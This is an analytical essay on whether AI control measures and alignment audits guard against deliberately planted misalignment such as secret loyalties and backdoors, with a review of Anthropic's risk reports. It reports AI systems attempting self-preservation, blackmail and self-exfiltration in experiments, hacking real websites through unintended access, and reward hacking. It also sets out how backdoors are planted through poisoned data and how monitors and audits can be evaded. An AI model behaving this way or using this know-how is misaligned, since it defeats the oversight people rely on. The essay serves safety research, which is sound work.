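# Do AI control and alignment audits protect against misalignment that someone planted?

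## What are engineered misalignment, AI control and alignment audits?

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI model pursues and the goals its developers or users want it to pursue. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on enormous amounts of text and then on examples and feedback. The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from a list of rules, so a finished model can have a goal or habit that nobody at the company knows about.

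A model can acquire such a goal in two ways. In emergent misalignment, training produces it by accident, for instance because the feedback rewarded something slightly different from what the developers meant. In engineered misalignment, a person plants it on purpose. Research on hidden goals has focused mostly on accidental cases and has produced two lines of defence. AI control tries to limit the harm a model can do even if the model is trying to do harm. An alignment audit systematically investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. It is not obvious that either works as well against a planted goal.

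### Where a goal came from, and what it is

A hidden goal's origin doesn't determine its content. Most hidden goals are probably either planted loyalties to a malicious person or accidental goals that seem alien to us, but there is at least one example of each of the four combinations of origin and content.

| | Favours a particular actor | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | Research models that favour one politician | A way around the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model |
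| **Emergent** | Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's views | Models that turned hostile after training on insecure code |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes a loyalty that researchers planted in a laboratory, using versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models. Under narrow conditions, these versions encourage users towards extreme acts in favour of a specific politician, but otherwise they work as ordinary assistants.

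The DeepSeek case happened outside a lab. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories. The text ended up in DeepSeek's training data, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote, so the claim that the planted text let users past the guardrails comes from the person who planted it.

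The standard example of an emergent goal with no beneficiary is an experiment described in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Researchers trained models on examples of insecure code, with nothing in the data about values, and the models became broadly malevolent, endorsing violence and asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers chose the code deliberately, but they did not train the models to be malevolent. Some papers reserve the phrase "emergent misalignment" for this effect. Here it covers any harmful goal or behaviour that arose from training without anyone intending it.

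Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days reporters had noticed that it often checked Musk's opinions before answering. It did so, for example, when asked about colonising Mars, according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and so searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI treated this as a fault. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company's updated instructions to the model stated that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) picked out the most relevant new line, which told the model to rely on its own analysis and not on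 the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison published a reasoning trace in which the model had to give a one-word answer on whom to support in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched for Musk's stance, then for Musk's own posts on the subject, got back 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

This behaviour favoured one named person in a publicly released product. It was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because that term requires somebody to have caused it on purpose. It was also not well hidden, since anyone who opened the displayed reasoning could see the search. But outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody intended it, and the reasoning would probably look much the same if an employee had deliberately trained the model to do this.

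*Loyalty Capture* (2026) provides more systematic evidence that models can favour a person without anyone telling them to. Over 5,757 trials, eight frontier models (the most capable of their time) made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the CEO to whom the model reported, despite explicit instructions to be objective. The lean seems to follow whoever holds the job in the scenario, so it is weaker than attachment to one fixed individual.

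### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a password or a set of clues that the code in front of the model belongs to a government agency. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, intentionally instilled disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) gives an adversary state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. A principal could also be an office, such as a presidency, regardless of who holds it.

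*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a standard backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the harmful act during training, and the model responds more or less automatically. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, such as "advance X's interests", and the model works out when and how to pursue it. This requires a fairly capable model, since it has to represent who X is and what X wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is worth the risk of detection, and choose an action that would actually help X.

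In practice the categories overlap, since a password can switch on a loyalty. Kwon and colleagues therefore place loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is how wide a range of circumstances brings the loyalty out, from one trigger that the attacker defined to the model continuously assessing whether the moment is right. Action-space breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do, from a single pre-specified act to whatever it judges best.

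A coding assistant that secretly serves a foreign intelligence agency can be narrow or broad on two scales: when it acts and what it does. If it inserts one particular flaw whenever it sees a certain string, it is narrow on both scales and hard to tell from a plain backdoor. It is broad on one scale if it waits for the string and then decides for itself how best to help the agency, or if it looks for a good moment in every project but only ever inserts the same flaw. It is broad on both if it looks for openings everywhere and chooses its own methods. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats loyalties that are broad on at least one scale as the most concerning.

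Banerjee and Aarne argue that a sophisticated loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is. The same kind of tampering that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it schemes to advance. When they wrote, they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme like this, and they expected that to change in the near future. Kwon and colleagues say that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models. I see no real conflict between these claims, since the demonstrations so far are narrow. However, judgements about what current models cannot do become outdated quickly in this field.

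### Who might plant a goal

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker, with very different access to the model.

| Attacker | Access | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| State | Network intrusion, recruited employees, compromised suppliers, deception of staff | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insider | Direct access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution; the limits of one person's access and expertise |
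| Terrorist group | Text placed in public datasets | Small budgets and limited skills; retaliation or prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Direct access to training systems and data, where the developer uses it for that work | The limits of its deployment; retraining or decommissioning |

They rate states as the most likely to try, and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, though they think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a similar list without terrorists, and adds that attackers may work together, for example when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee.

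The most important distinction in access is between attackers who can reach only public data and those who can reach more. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the open internet, where anyone can publish. A small number of malicious documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which 250 did so in models of quite different sizes. But an outsider cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or what the model learns from it, and Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether this route could ever produce a sophisticated loyalty. Later stages of training use mostly private data, so tampering with them generally requires an insider, who can also study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an attacker could replace the finished model with a doctored copy.

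An executive is an insider with the authority to override security rules and perhaps to direct the people who run the safeguards.

The line between accidental and engineered misalignment is less clear when a misaligned AI is responsible. If a model picks up a bad goal by accident and then tampers with its successor's training, the successor's goal was planted deliberately, but not by a person. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time probably couldn't do this. Still, models do have the opportunity, because AI companies already use them to write code and many want to automate AI research as well.

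### Limiting a bad model, and finding one

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that "control" in engineering usually means regulating a running system so that it does what its operators want. AI control is narrower, because its safeguards have to work against a system that may be trying to defeat them. This concern has some experimental support. The same document reports that models have attempted self-preservation, blackmail and "self-exfiltration" (copying themselves out of the developer's systems) in controlled experiments under specific circumstances.

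Banerjee and Aarne compare AI control to "zero trust" in network security. Older defences treated everything behind the firewall as safe, while a zero-trust network keeps checking every user and device. Similarly, operators don't trust a model after release just because it passed tests beforehand. They log and review what it does, and scrutinise sensitive operations more closely. They also inspect its intermediate reasoning, confine it to well-defined tasks, and run it in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do. Operators can do all this without judging the model's motives, so one might hope that these measures work whether or not someone planted those motives.

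Developers can run a control evaluation to test whether the safeguards are good enough. According to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), the test should determine whether the safeguards would still prevent real harm if the model were unreliable and nobody noticed. A red team, a group of people assigned to attack the system, acts as a hostile model and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. The more damage the red team can do, the worse the safeguards are. A good result gives no evidence about whether the actual model is hostile.

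An alignment audit looks for a hidden objective in a model. If the audit finds one and the developer trusts the finding, the developer can retrain the model or decline to release it. How much an auditor can find depends heavily on access. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, so they can ask questions, set up scenarios and look for patterns in the answers. This works well enough for behaviour that is always present, such as a consistent political slant, which will show up if the auditor asks about enough sensitive topics. It works less well for a backdoor, which has no visible effect until its trigger appears in an input, because the auditor may never find the trigger.

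White-box access also lets auditors examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activity inside the model as it processes text. Interpretability researchers use these to try to work out how a model produces its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover either backdoors or sophisticated loyalties, and say that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. They don't claim that white-box methods are conclusive. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, a full examination is expensive, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade the auditors' detection methods. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend giving auditors the training data where possible, since the tampering may be easier to spot there than in the finished model.

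An auditor who finds nothing can't be sure whether the model has no flaw or the audit missed it. Researchers therefore test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for animals that are harder to study. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score the auditors' answers. The Qwen models that favour a politician are model organisms, and their makers tried black-box methods on them at five levels of auditor knowledge and access. Every model organism with a planted goal is a small case of engineered misalignment, but its makers decide how hard to hide the flaw, whereas an attacker would want to hide it as well as possible.

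## Why might safeguards built for a scheming AI work whoever gave it its goal?

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* says a company's safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if its AIs are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those measures. This standard does not depend on how the AIs became misaligned. Measures that can withstand an AI trying as hard as it can to get round them should work whether the AI picked up its goal by accident or a foreign intelligence service planted it.

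Organisations already treat disloyal employees in much the same way. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, a talk to security specialists, describes a search for ideas in physical security, cryptography and books about coups, and calls computer security's work on insider threats the most relevant field by far. A bank that requires two people to approve a large payment doesn't need to know whether a dishonest clerk has gambling debts or has taken a bribe from a criminal gang, because the clerk needs a second signature either way.

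Control also helps because it works at the point where harm would happen. Whatever its goal, a hostile model can only do damage through its outputs, such as the code it writes or the commands it runs. If a model has a harmful hidden goal but is never able to act on it, control has succeeded, even if every audit failed.

Redwood Research thinks companies could meet this standard without fundamental research breakthroughs, but it makes that claim only for the first AIs useful enough to transform the economy. The claim might not be true of much more capable AIs.

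### The argument as a formula

The formula below is a reconstruction of this argument, not a quotation from anyone who makes it.

Let S be the safeguards, including the people who respond to warnings. A behaviour, p, is a complete plan of action: what the model would do in every situation it might meet. "Work honestly until a certain word appears, then insert a flaw" is one such behaviour. P is the set of all the behaviours that the red team could choose in a control evaluation. L(p, S) is the expected harm if the model follows p while S is in place, and ε is the most harm that the company will accept. The evaluation should support this claim:

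L(p, S) ≤ ε for every p in P

Suppose someone has planted a goal in the real model, and the goal leads the model to follow some behaviour q. If q is in P, then L(q, S) ≤ ε. The bound doesn't depend on where q came from. Two models that would do the same things in the same situations get the same value of L, even if one went wrong by accident and a spy trained the other.

The argument depends heavily on the word "every". A red team looks for the worst behaviour it can find, so the claim is about the maximum harm. An attacker who designs a model to be as damaging as possible can't exceed that maximum as long as the model's behaviour falls within P. If the company had only measured the average harm of hostile behaviours, it would matter a lot who gave the model its goal, because a competent attacker would choose something worse than average.

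A control evaluation is meant to put an upper bound on harm, but no red team can try everything, and a cleverer opponent might find a more harmful behaviour than the worst one the team found. The result is therefore only an estimate of the bound, and its accuracy depends on how well the red team searched.

With a good bound, the company also wouldn't need to estimate how likely it is that someone tampered with the model, which it has very little evidence about. Let h be the chance that the model is hostile, and a the chance that an audit catches a hostile model before release. The expected harm from hostile behaviour is then at most h × (1 − a) × ε. Since h and 1 − a can't be greater than 1, the expected harm can't exceed ε, even if the model is certain to be hostile and the audit is useless.

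### Four conditions

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument takes for granted. Suppose that a successful act of sabotage would cause damage D. The safeguards flag an attempt with probability d, and when they do, the staff stop it in time with probability r. The expected harm from an attempt is

L = D × (1 − d × r)

Suppose the limit ε is 0.1D. In the tests, the safeguards flag even the best-hidden sabotage with probability 0.95, and the company assumes that its staff always respond. L is then 0.05D, so the safeguards pass. But the real figure could be much higher in four ways, and ruling out each one gives a condition.

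| Condition | What has to be true | Example of failure | Harm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The hostile behaviours considered in the test include those the planted model would use | The red team tries obvious sabotage, but the real model writes subtle bugs | d is 0.5 for the untested behaviour, so L = 0.5D |
| Transfer | Detection rates measured on test models hold for the model an attacker would make | The real model is better than the test model at disguising the same bug | d falls to 0.8, so L = 0.2D |
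| Integrity | The safeguards, records and model in use are the ones that were tested | Someone with access to the monitor makes it ignore the sabotage | d falls to 0, so L = D |
| Response | The people who receive a warning want to act on it and can | Half of the warnings go to a manager who is in on the plot | r falls to 0.5, so L = 0.525D |

Any one of these failures is enough to break the limit.

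Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional scenario that shows why range is hard to guarantee. In 2028, Chinese intelligence has tampered with a popular coding agent so that it inserts subtle flaws only when it recognises American software. The rate of flaws stays normal for AI-generated code, and the company doesn't discover the problem for nine months. By then the attackers have used the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems.

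An accidentally misaligned model could write the same flaws, but it would probably gain less from them, because nobody outside would be waiting to exploit them. A model with planted misalignment may have a principal who knows what to look for, so the same outputs can do more harm. This complicates the claim that origin doesn't matter. The red team therefore has to consider what the model and its principal could do together. If it imagines an AI acting alone, it may underestimate L even for behaviour it has tested.

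In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues say robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to "subtle, low-stakes actions". That would be a substantial achievement, but the red team would still have to check that many such actions together remain low-stakes.

The transfer condition is needed because testers can't work out d from theory and have to measure it. In a control evaluation, they usually use a stand-in for the hostile model, where the red team writes the sabotage itself or instructs a model to attempt it. A model that an attacker has trained specifically for sabotage might be more skilful than this stand-in. Testers can allow for this by giving the red team advantages that a real model wouldn't have, such as extra time or a full description of the safeguards, but they have to guess how large an advantage is enough.

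An attacker can compromise the test by changing either the safeguards or the model. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to install a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. The filter became only slightly less robust overall, so red-teaming, the kind of test the company relies on to measure d, could miss the change.

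Defending against a swapped model is simpler. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies compute a hash of the approved model, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and regularly compare it with the model in use. This is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare against. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model is harmless, because someone could have planted the goal before the company took the fingerprint. This is less of a problem for control, because the control evaluation already assumed that the model was hostile. Its result still applies as long as the safeguards and the model's abilities haven't changed since the test.

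Staff have to be willing to act on a warning, and they have to act in time. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that companies log what their models do and review the logs afterwards. But it says this helps much only if the person trying to seize power needs many harmful responses from the model. In a military system, one harmful response might be enough for a catastrophe, and a warning the next morning would come too late. In the formula, r would then be close to zero even if the staff were honest and diligent.

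Range, transfer and integrity can all fail when the misalignment is accidental. For example, a misaligned AI with access to the company's systems might tamper with its own monitor. The origin of the misalignment probably matters most for response. If a goal arose by accident, nobody at the company wanted it there, so whoever receives the warning has little reason to protect the model, except perhaps a commercial one. But someone who planted a goal wants the model to succeed, and may work at the company.

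### Why the argument is weaker for audits

People sometimes extend the argument to alignment audits, reasoning that a planted goal is a kind of hidden goal, so an audit that looks for hidden goals should find it. This is reasonable up to a point, but the evidence for audits is of a different kind. A control evaluation is meant to put an upper limit on the harm from any behaviour in a set, whereas the evidence for an audit method is a detection rate, the share of hidden goals that auditors found in a sample of models that researchers had built.

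Suppose auditors examine 20 models with hidden goals and find the goal in all 20. Even if the next model comes from the same source, their chance of missing its goal could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. But an attacker's model doesn't come from that source. The attacker chooses how to make it and would prefer a method unlike any used for the 20, so the auditors' results on those models put no limit on how badly the audit might do against this one.

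Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a training-data filter can remove 99.9% of poisoned text and still fail against an attacker who chooses how much to publish. They start from the finding that 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text), can plant a backdoor. To get that much past the filter, an attacker could publish a thousand times as much. The resulting 287 million tokens would still be only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches 99.9% of text written specifically to evade it, which is generous to the defender.

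So far, the main worry about audits for planted loyalties is that they do badly even on researchers' models, rather than whether their results would transfer to an attacker's. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that black-box detection improves when auditors know who the principal is, but "remains low overall". Such results give little reason for confidence that an audit would catch a loyalty planted by an attacker.

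It would be hard to turn an audit's record into a bound, mainly because researchers can only test an audit on a model that actually has a hidden goal. Each new idea about how to hide one may therefore require another round of training. In a control evaluation, the red team only has to imitate a model with a hidden goal, so it can try a new kind of sabotage by writing an example. It is also unclear what set of possibilities the researchers testing an audit should search. A red team can at least list what a coding agent is able to do in a particular company's systems, such as editing files and running commands, but nobody has a comparable list of all the ways to train a model.

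The difference is one of degree, however. Control evaluations also rely on measured detection rates, and they are worth little if the red team is weak. Audits can also become more adversarial. Forethought's report on coups recommends that a red team try to insert secret loyalties into a company's models, under conditions as realistic as possible, to test the company's security and audits together. The result would be the worst loyalty the red team could get past the auditors, which is much closer to what a control evaluation provides than a score on a fixed set of models is.

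### Do planted goals need research of their own?

To keep AI companies' models from having secret loyalties or helping someone seize power, the report on coups recommends alignment audits, monitoring, reviews of logged activity, strong information security and stress tests. A company would want nearly all of these even if it were only worried about an AI that had gone wrong by accident and might try to take over. In both cases, an AI with a hidden goal gains access to important systems and waits for a chance to use that access. The report also says that an auditing method Marks and colleagues developed for emergent objectives applies "even more directly" to secret loyalties.

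The report also recommends that different teams control different stages of a model's development, that military AI come from more than one developer, and that no single official command enough military AI for a coup. These measures might help against accidental misalignment, but they are mainly meant to stop a person from abusing a position of power. They mostly concern integrity and response, which a better monitor or audit can't provide on its own.

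*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that safeguards don't just work equally well against secret loyalties and misalignment, but that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against. This is partly because a loyalty always comes with an attacker whom defenders can identify and deter. But deterrence requires both credible detection and a credible response, and the author isn't confident that AI companies have the necessary monitoring, logging and security. The argument for control holds even if planted goals are no easier to defend against, as long as they lead to behaviour that the tests already covered.

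Researchers on secret loyalties tend to emphasise how these differ from other threats. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls them a "distinct, neglected threat" that technical researchers should prioritise. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that when a model chooses its own harmful actions, this changes what detection should look for, what data filters can catch and what monitors should target.

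A broad secret loyalty differs from an ordinary backdoor, but it looks much more like a scheming AI. Control researchers already assume that the model picks its own moment and method. The differences from backdoors are therefore a good reason to doubt that older backdoor defences will work, but not much of a reason to doubt control.

The disagreement about research is also smaller than it first appears. One of the five directions in the agenda by Kwon and colleagues is to test whether existing detection and auditing methods work on secret loyalties, which would check the transfer condition. Another is about what to do if the safety monitors are compromised, which is the integrity condition. Someone who believed the argument for equal protection would want both kinds of research, because the argument depends on both conditions.

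A more practical reason to study planted goals separately is that a company might stop using control even though it would still work against them. In a reply to a reader, one of the agenda's authors says they have in mind scenarios where emergent misalignment isn't too much of a worry and developers are fairly good at giving models the goals they intend. A company in that situation might decide that its models don't scheme and stop paying for expensive safeguards against scheming. But if developers can reliably give a model the goals they want, an attacker with the same access probably can too. The same author thinks that for superintelligent AI, the problem starts to look very similar to the standard concerns about alignment.

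Banerjee and Aarne recommend control for much the same reason as its supporters do: a company may never be certain that nobody has tampered with its model. But they treat it as only one of four layers of defence, alongside securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data and auditing the model. They call control the least developed of the four and say that no single method provides complete protection. A limit on harm holds only while the safeguards in use are the ones that were tested, and control depends on infrastructure security to ensure that.

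## Do published risk assessments count goals that people plant?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several risk assessments detailed enough to check whether they cover planted goals, and they mostly don't. This omission matters because a good deal of the evidence in them doesn't apply to planted goals. An assessment of the risk from scheming would more or less cover planted goals too if safeguards against a scheming AI worked regardless of who gave it its goal.

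### What the reports leave out

In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, and excluded threats where "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has the same exclusion and rating.

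It isn't obvious which side of this line a planted goal falls on. Suppose an employee trains a model to serve a foreign government and then leaves the company, and a year later the model ruins a safety experiment on its own initiative. The model does the damage, but only because a person wanted it to. Anthropic probably meant to leave such cases out. The eight routes to catastrophe it analyses in the Opus 4.6 report are all things that a model does. It mentions data poisoning and deliberate sabotage of training as a caveat to another argument, saying it has measures against most of them but "cannot rule them out definitively".

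In one of the eight routes, a misaligned model poisons the training data of future models. So a goal counts if an AI plants it in its successor, but doesn't seem to count if an employee plants it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the whole company and has four threat models. Two concern people who use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The third, sabotage, "revolves around AI autonomously causing harm". The fourth concerns AI that automates research and development. If humans stay in control of such AI, the report says, faster progress could still upset the balance of power within and between nations. That could happen without a hidden goal, because some people would have better technology than their rivals. A secretly loyal model fits neither the third nor the fourth threat model, because the sabotage analysis considers a model whose hidden goal has no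 person behind it, and the research analysis considers people who gain power from a model that does what they openly ask.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude automating research is very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

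Two months later, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The update's threat model leaves out intentional misuse and "honest mistakes", although in February the company had counted honest mistakes as one way a model might cause a catastrophe. Misuse doesn't quite describe a planted goal, because it normally means that a user asks a model for something harmful, whereas a model with a planted goal may harm a user who asked for nothing wrong.

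### The change in August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating from very low to low for catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi reports that the company now separates "engineered" from "naturally emerging" misalignment, and that a goal an AI plants on purpose counts as engineered too.

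The detailed analysis still covers only naturally emerging misalignment, but Anthropic now gives a reason for this limit. Its eighth main claim, quoted by thezvi, is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, so it is "reasonable to confine our analysis to naturally-emerging misalignment".

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the same report, gives Anthropic's two arguments for this claim and calls them "unsatisfying". The first is that the current training process makes it difficult to insert a capable backdoor that evades detection. The second is that people act out of self-interest, so they are unlikely to want to engineer a catastrophe.

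The Opus 4.6 report gives some evidence for the first argument. Anthropic says that its researchers have tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a coherent or subtle hidden goal. In one project they needed "heavy-handed training tactics" to instil the goal, and then intensive further training to stop the model from readily confessing it. Nobody would do that further training by accident, so this is fairly good evidence that a well-hidden goal would not arise accidentally, but it is weaker evidence against an attacker, who could do all of this deliberately. The experiments show that planting a well-hidden goal takes a lot of work, which probably rules out someone who can only post text on the internet. An insider would have to get the extra training past colleagues, and how hard that is depends much more on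 the company's security than on the model. thezvi suspects that the first argument is wrong, but doesn't want to give details in public.

The second argument seems weaker, because people who don't want everyone dead, out of self-interest, may still want power. Anthropic's February Risk Report counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as catastrophic, and a successful coup in a nuclear-armed state would arguably qualify. The people who took power would have had a strong selfish reason to plan it. thezvi adds that somebody could plant a flaw for one purpose and cause something much worse. For example, an intelligence service might plant a backdoor to read a rival's military plans, and the model might then do something in a crisis that the service never wanted.

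There is also a problem with the arithmetic. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out how Anthropic divides the total risk, which is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models that nobody prevents. In simplified notation:

R = R(covered) + R(other) + R(engineered)

R(covered) is the risk from naturally emerging misalignment through the eight routes, R(other) is the risk from naturally emerging misalignment through any other route, and R(engineered) is the risk from misalignment that someone caused on purpose. A sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, the total can't be "very low" if the engineered part is "low". thezvi also reports that Anthropic thought its arguments about the covered part would support "very low", but chose "low" out of caution. Taken literally, this means that planted goals may contribute more risk than all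 eight routes combined, though those routes get most of the attention. The labels have no strict definition, so this comparison is rough. Still, it is odd to leave out engineered risk for being low when the covered risk might be lower.

### Which evidence would survive tampering?

Anthropic's case that its models are safe starts with how it trains them. In the Opus 4.6 report, the company claims that any model it trains under its "current standard practices" in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Many people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, including for fairly important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs of such goals. Opus 4.6 had similar training and abilities, so Anthropic infers that its goals were probably similar too.

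Anthropic also checked whether its training might reward a model for seeking power. Much of the training consists of tasks that a program scores automatically. The company gave Opus 4.5 the code for every kind of task and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each might encourage power-seeking or very broad ambitions. The rating failed to run for a few, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic thinks dangerous goals would most likely come from reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat on its tasks and the habit spreads to other behaviour, and it describes several measures to prevent this.

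All of this is relevant to accidental misalignment but barely relevant to a model that someone tampered with, because tampering is not part of the standard practices. An attacker who wants to make a model loyal to a general doesn't need practice tasks that reward power-seeking or a model that learns to cheat.

Let t be the chance that someone has successfully planted a goal in a model, and e the chance that ordinary training has produced one by accident. The chance that the model has a hidden goal is then

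t + (1 − t) × e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that t and e are both 1%, which makes the total 1.99%. If the company studies its training process so well that e falls to 0.1%, the total only falls to about 1.1%. Further work on training incentives can't get it below 1%. To lower t, the company would need evidence about who could change the training data and whether anyone did.

Anthropic's argument about patient models has the same weakness. A model might avoid detection by doing nothing suspicious for months after release, so a clean record would prove little. Anthropic finds it very unlikely that models at or below the current frontier would become misaligned in this way without earlier, clumsier failures that gave the company some warning. This reasoning makes sense if bad goals develop gradually from one model to the next. But an attacker can make the clumsy versions elsewhere, for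 example by practising on openly available models, and Anthropic would never see them.

Tests of the finished model do better, since they examine its behavior and internal workings and could in principle find a planted goal too. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the model through simulated scenarios, studied its internals, monitored early use and had outsiders test it. It found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. However, Anthropic uses "coherent" to mean that a goal drives the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. A backdoor causes misalignment only in particular contexts, and the company admits that its case is "somewhat weaker" for misalignment of that kind, because finding it depends on which scenarios the testers try.

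Evidence about a model's limits should also apply to planted goals to some extent, because a model that isn't capable of sabotage can't commit it for a foreign government either. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave Opus 4 an innocent task and a secret harmful one, and measured whether it could do both without getting caught. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the secret task in its reasoning. But Anthropic tried only prompts and a little extra training to make the model better at this, and was not highly confident that it had seen the best the model could do. An attacker might train the model for much longer, and a simple backdoor requires less capability.

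METR (2025) raised a related doubt in its review of the pilot report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. A trained response to a trigger would be roughly this kind of reasoning, and experience with earlier models doesn't help rule it out if someone has changed the new one.

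Claims about models' limits also become outdated quickly. Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By August 2026 Anthropic had much more capable models, and its most important claim was that they were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. thezvi notes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

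Monitoring is the evidence most likely to survive, since it doesn't depend on where a goal came from. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out the argument from August. A model that wants to do harm will probably try many times, and many of those attempts will happen where monitors can see them. Anthropic will then probably detect at least one, and once it does, it will probably be able to deal with the problem. If the monitors catch each attempt independently with probability c, the chance that they catch at least one of n attempts is

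1 − (1 − c)^n

If c, the chance of catching any one attempt, is 5%, a monitor has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts. But if the model makes only one attempt, the chance is 5%, and an attacker can plant a goal that leads the model to act only once, when it matters most. Anthropic seems aware of this problem, since it applies the argument only to reversible harm and excludes deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. It had already said in the pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

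A more basic reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice is that it missed earlier incidents in its own tests. thezvi points out that in one set of tests, the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at its competitor OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. As far as anyone knows, no planted goal was involved, but a model with one could have used the same access.

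### What an exclusion implies

A company can leave a risk out of a report because the report is about something else, so the omission doesn't show how large the risk is. Anthropic wrote the pilot as practice for commitments it expected to face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Introducing the pilot on Anthropic's alignment blog, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the policy had so far mainly addressed misuse by people, and that the new commitments concern risks that "initiate from the model's own behavior". The February Risk Report likewise covers the threats to which Anthropic gives the highest priority, and the company says these aren't the only risks it considers important.

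"Very low" in these reports is therefore not a rating of planted goals. The reports make this clear, and so do some of their readers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the February assessment looked at actions taken largely by models themselves, without nefarious input from humans. METR (2026) noted in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic did not aim to cover other negative impacts. METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4 was low has the same limits as the report it reviewed.

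In August, Anthropic went beyond excluding this risk and said that it is low. That claim can be wrong, so it needs its own evidence about who can alter the training data, how the company would find out, and what happened when someone tried altering it as a test.

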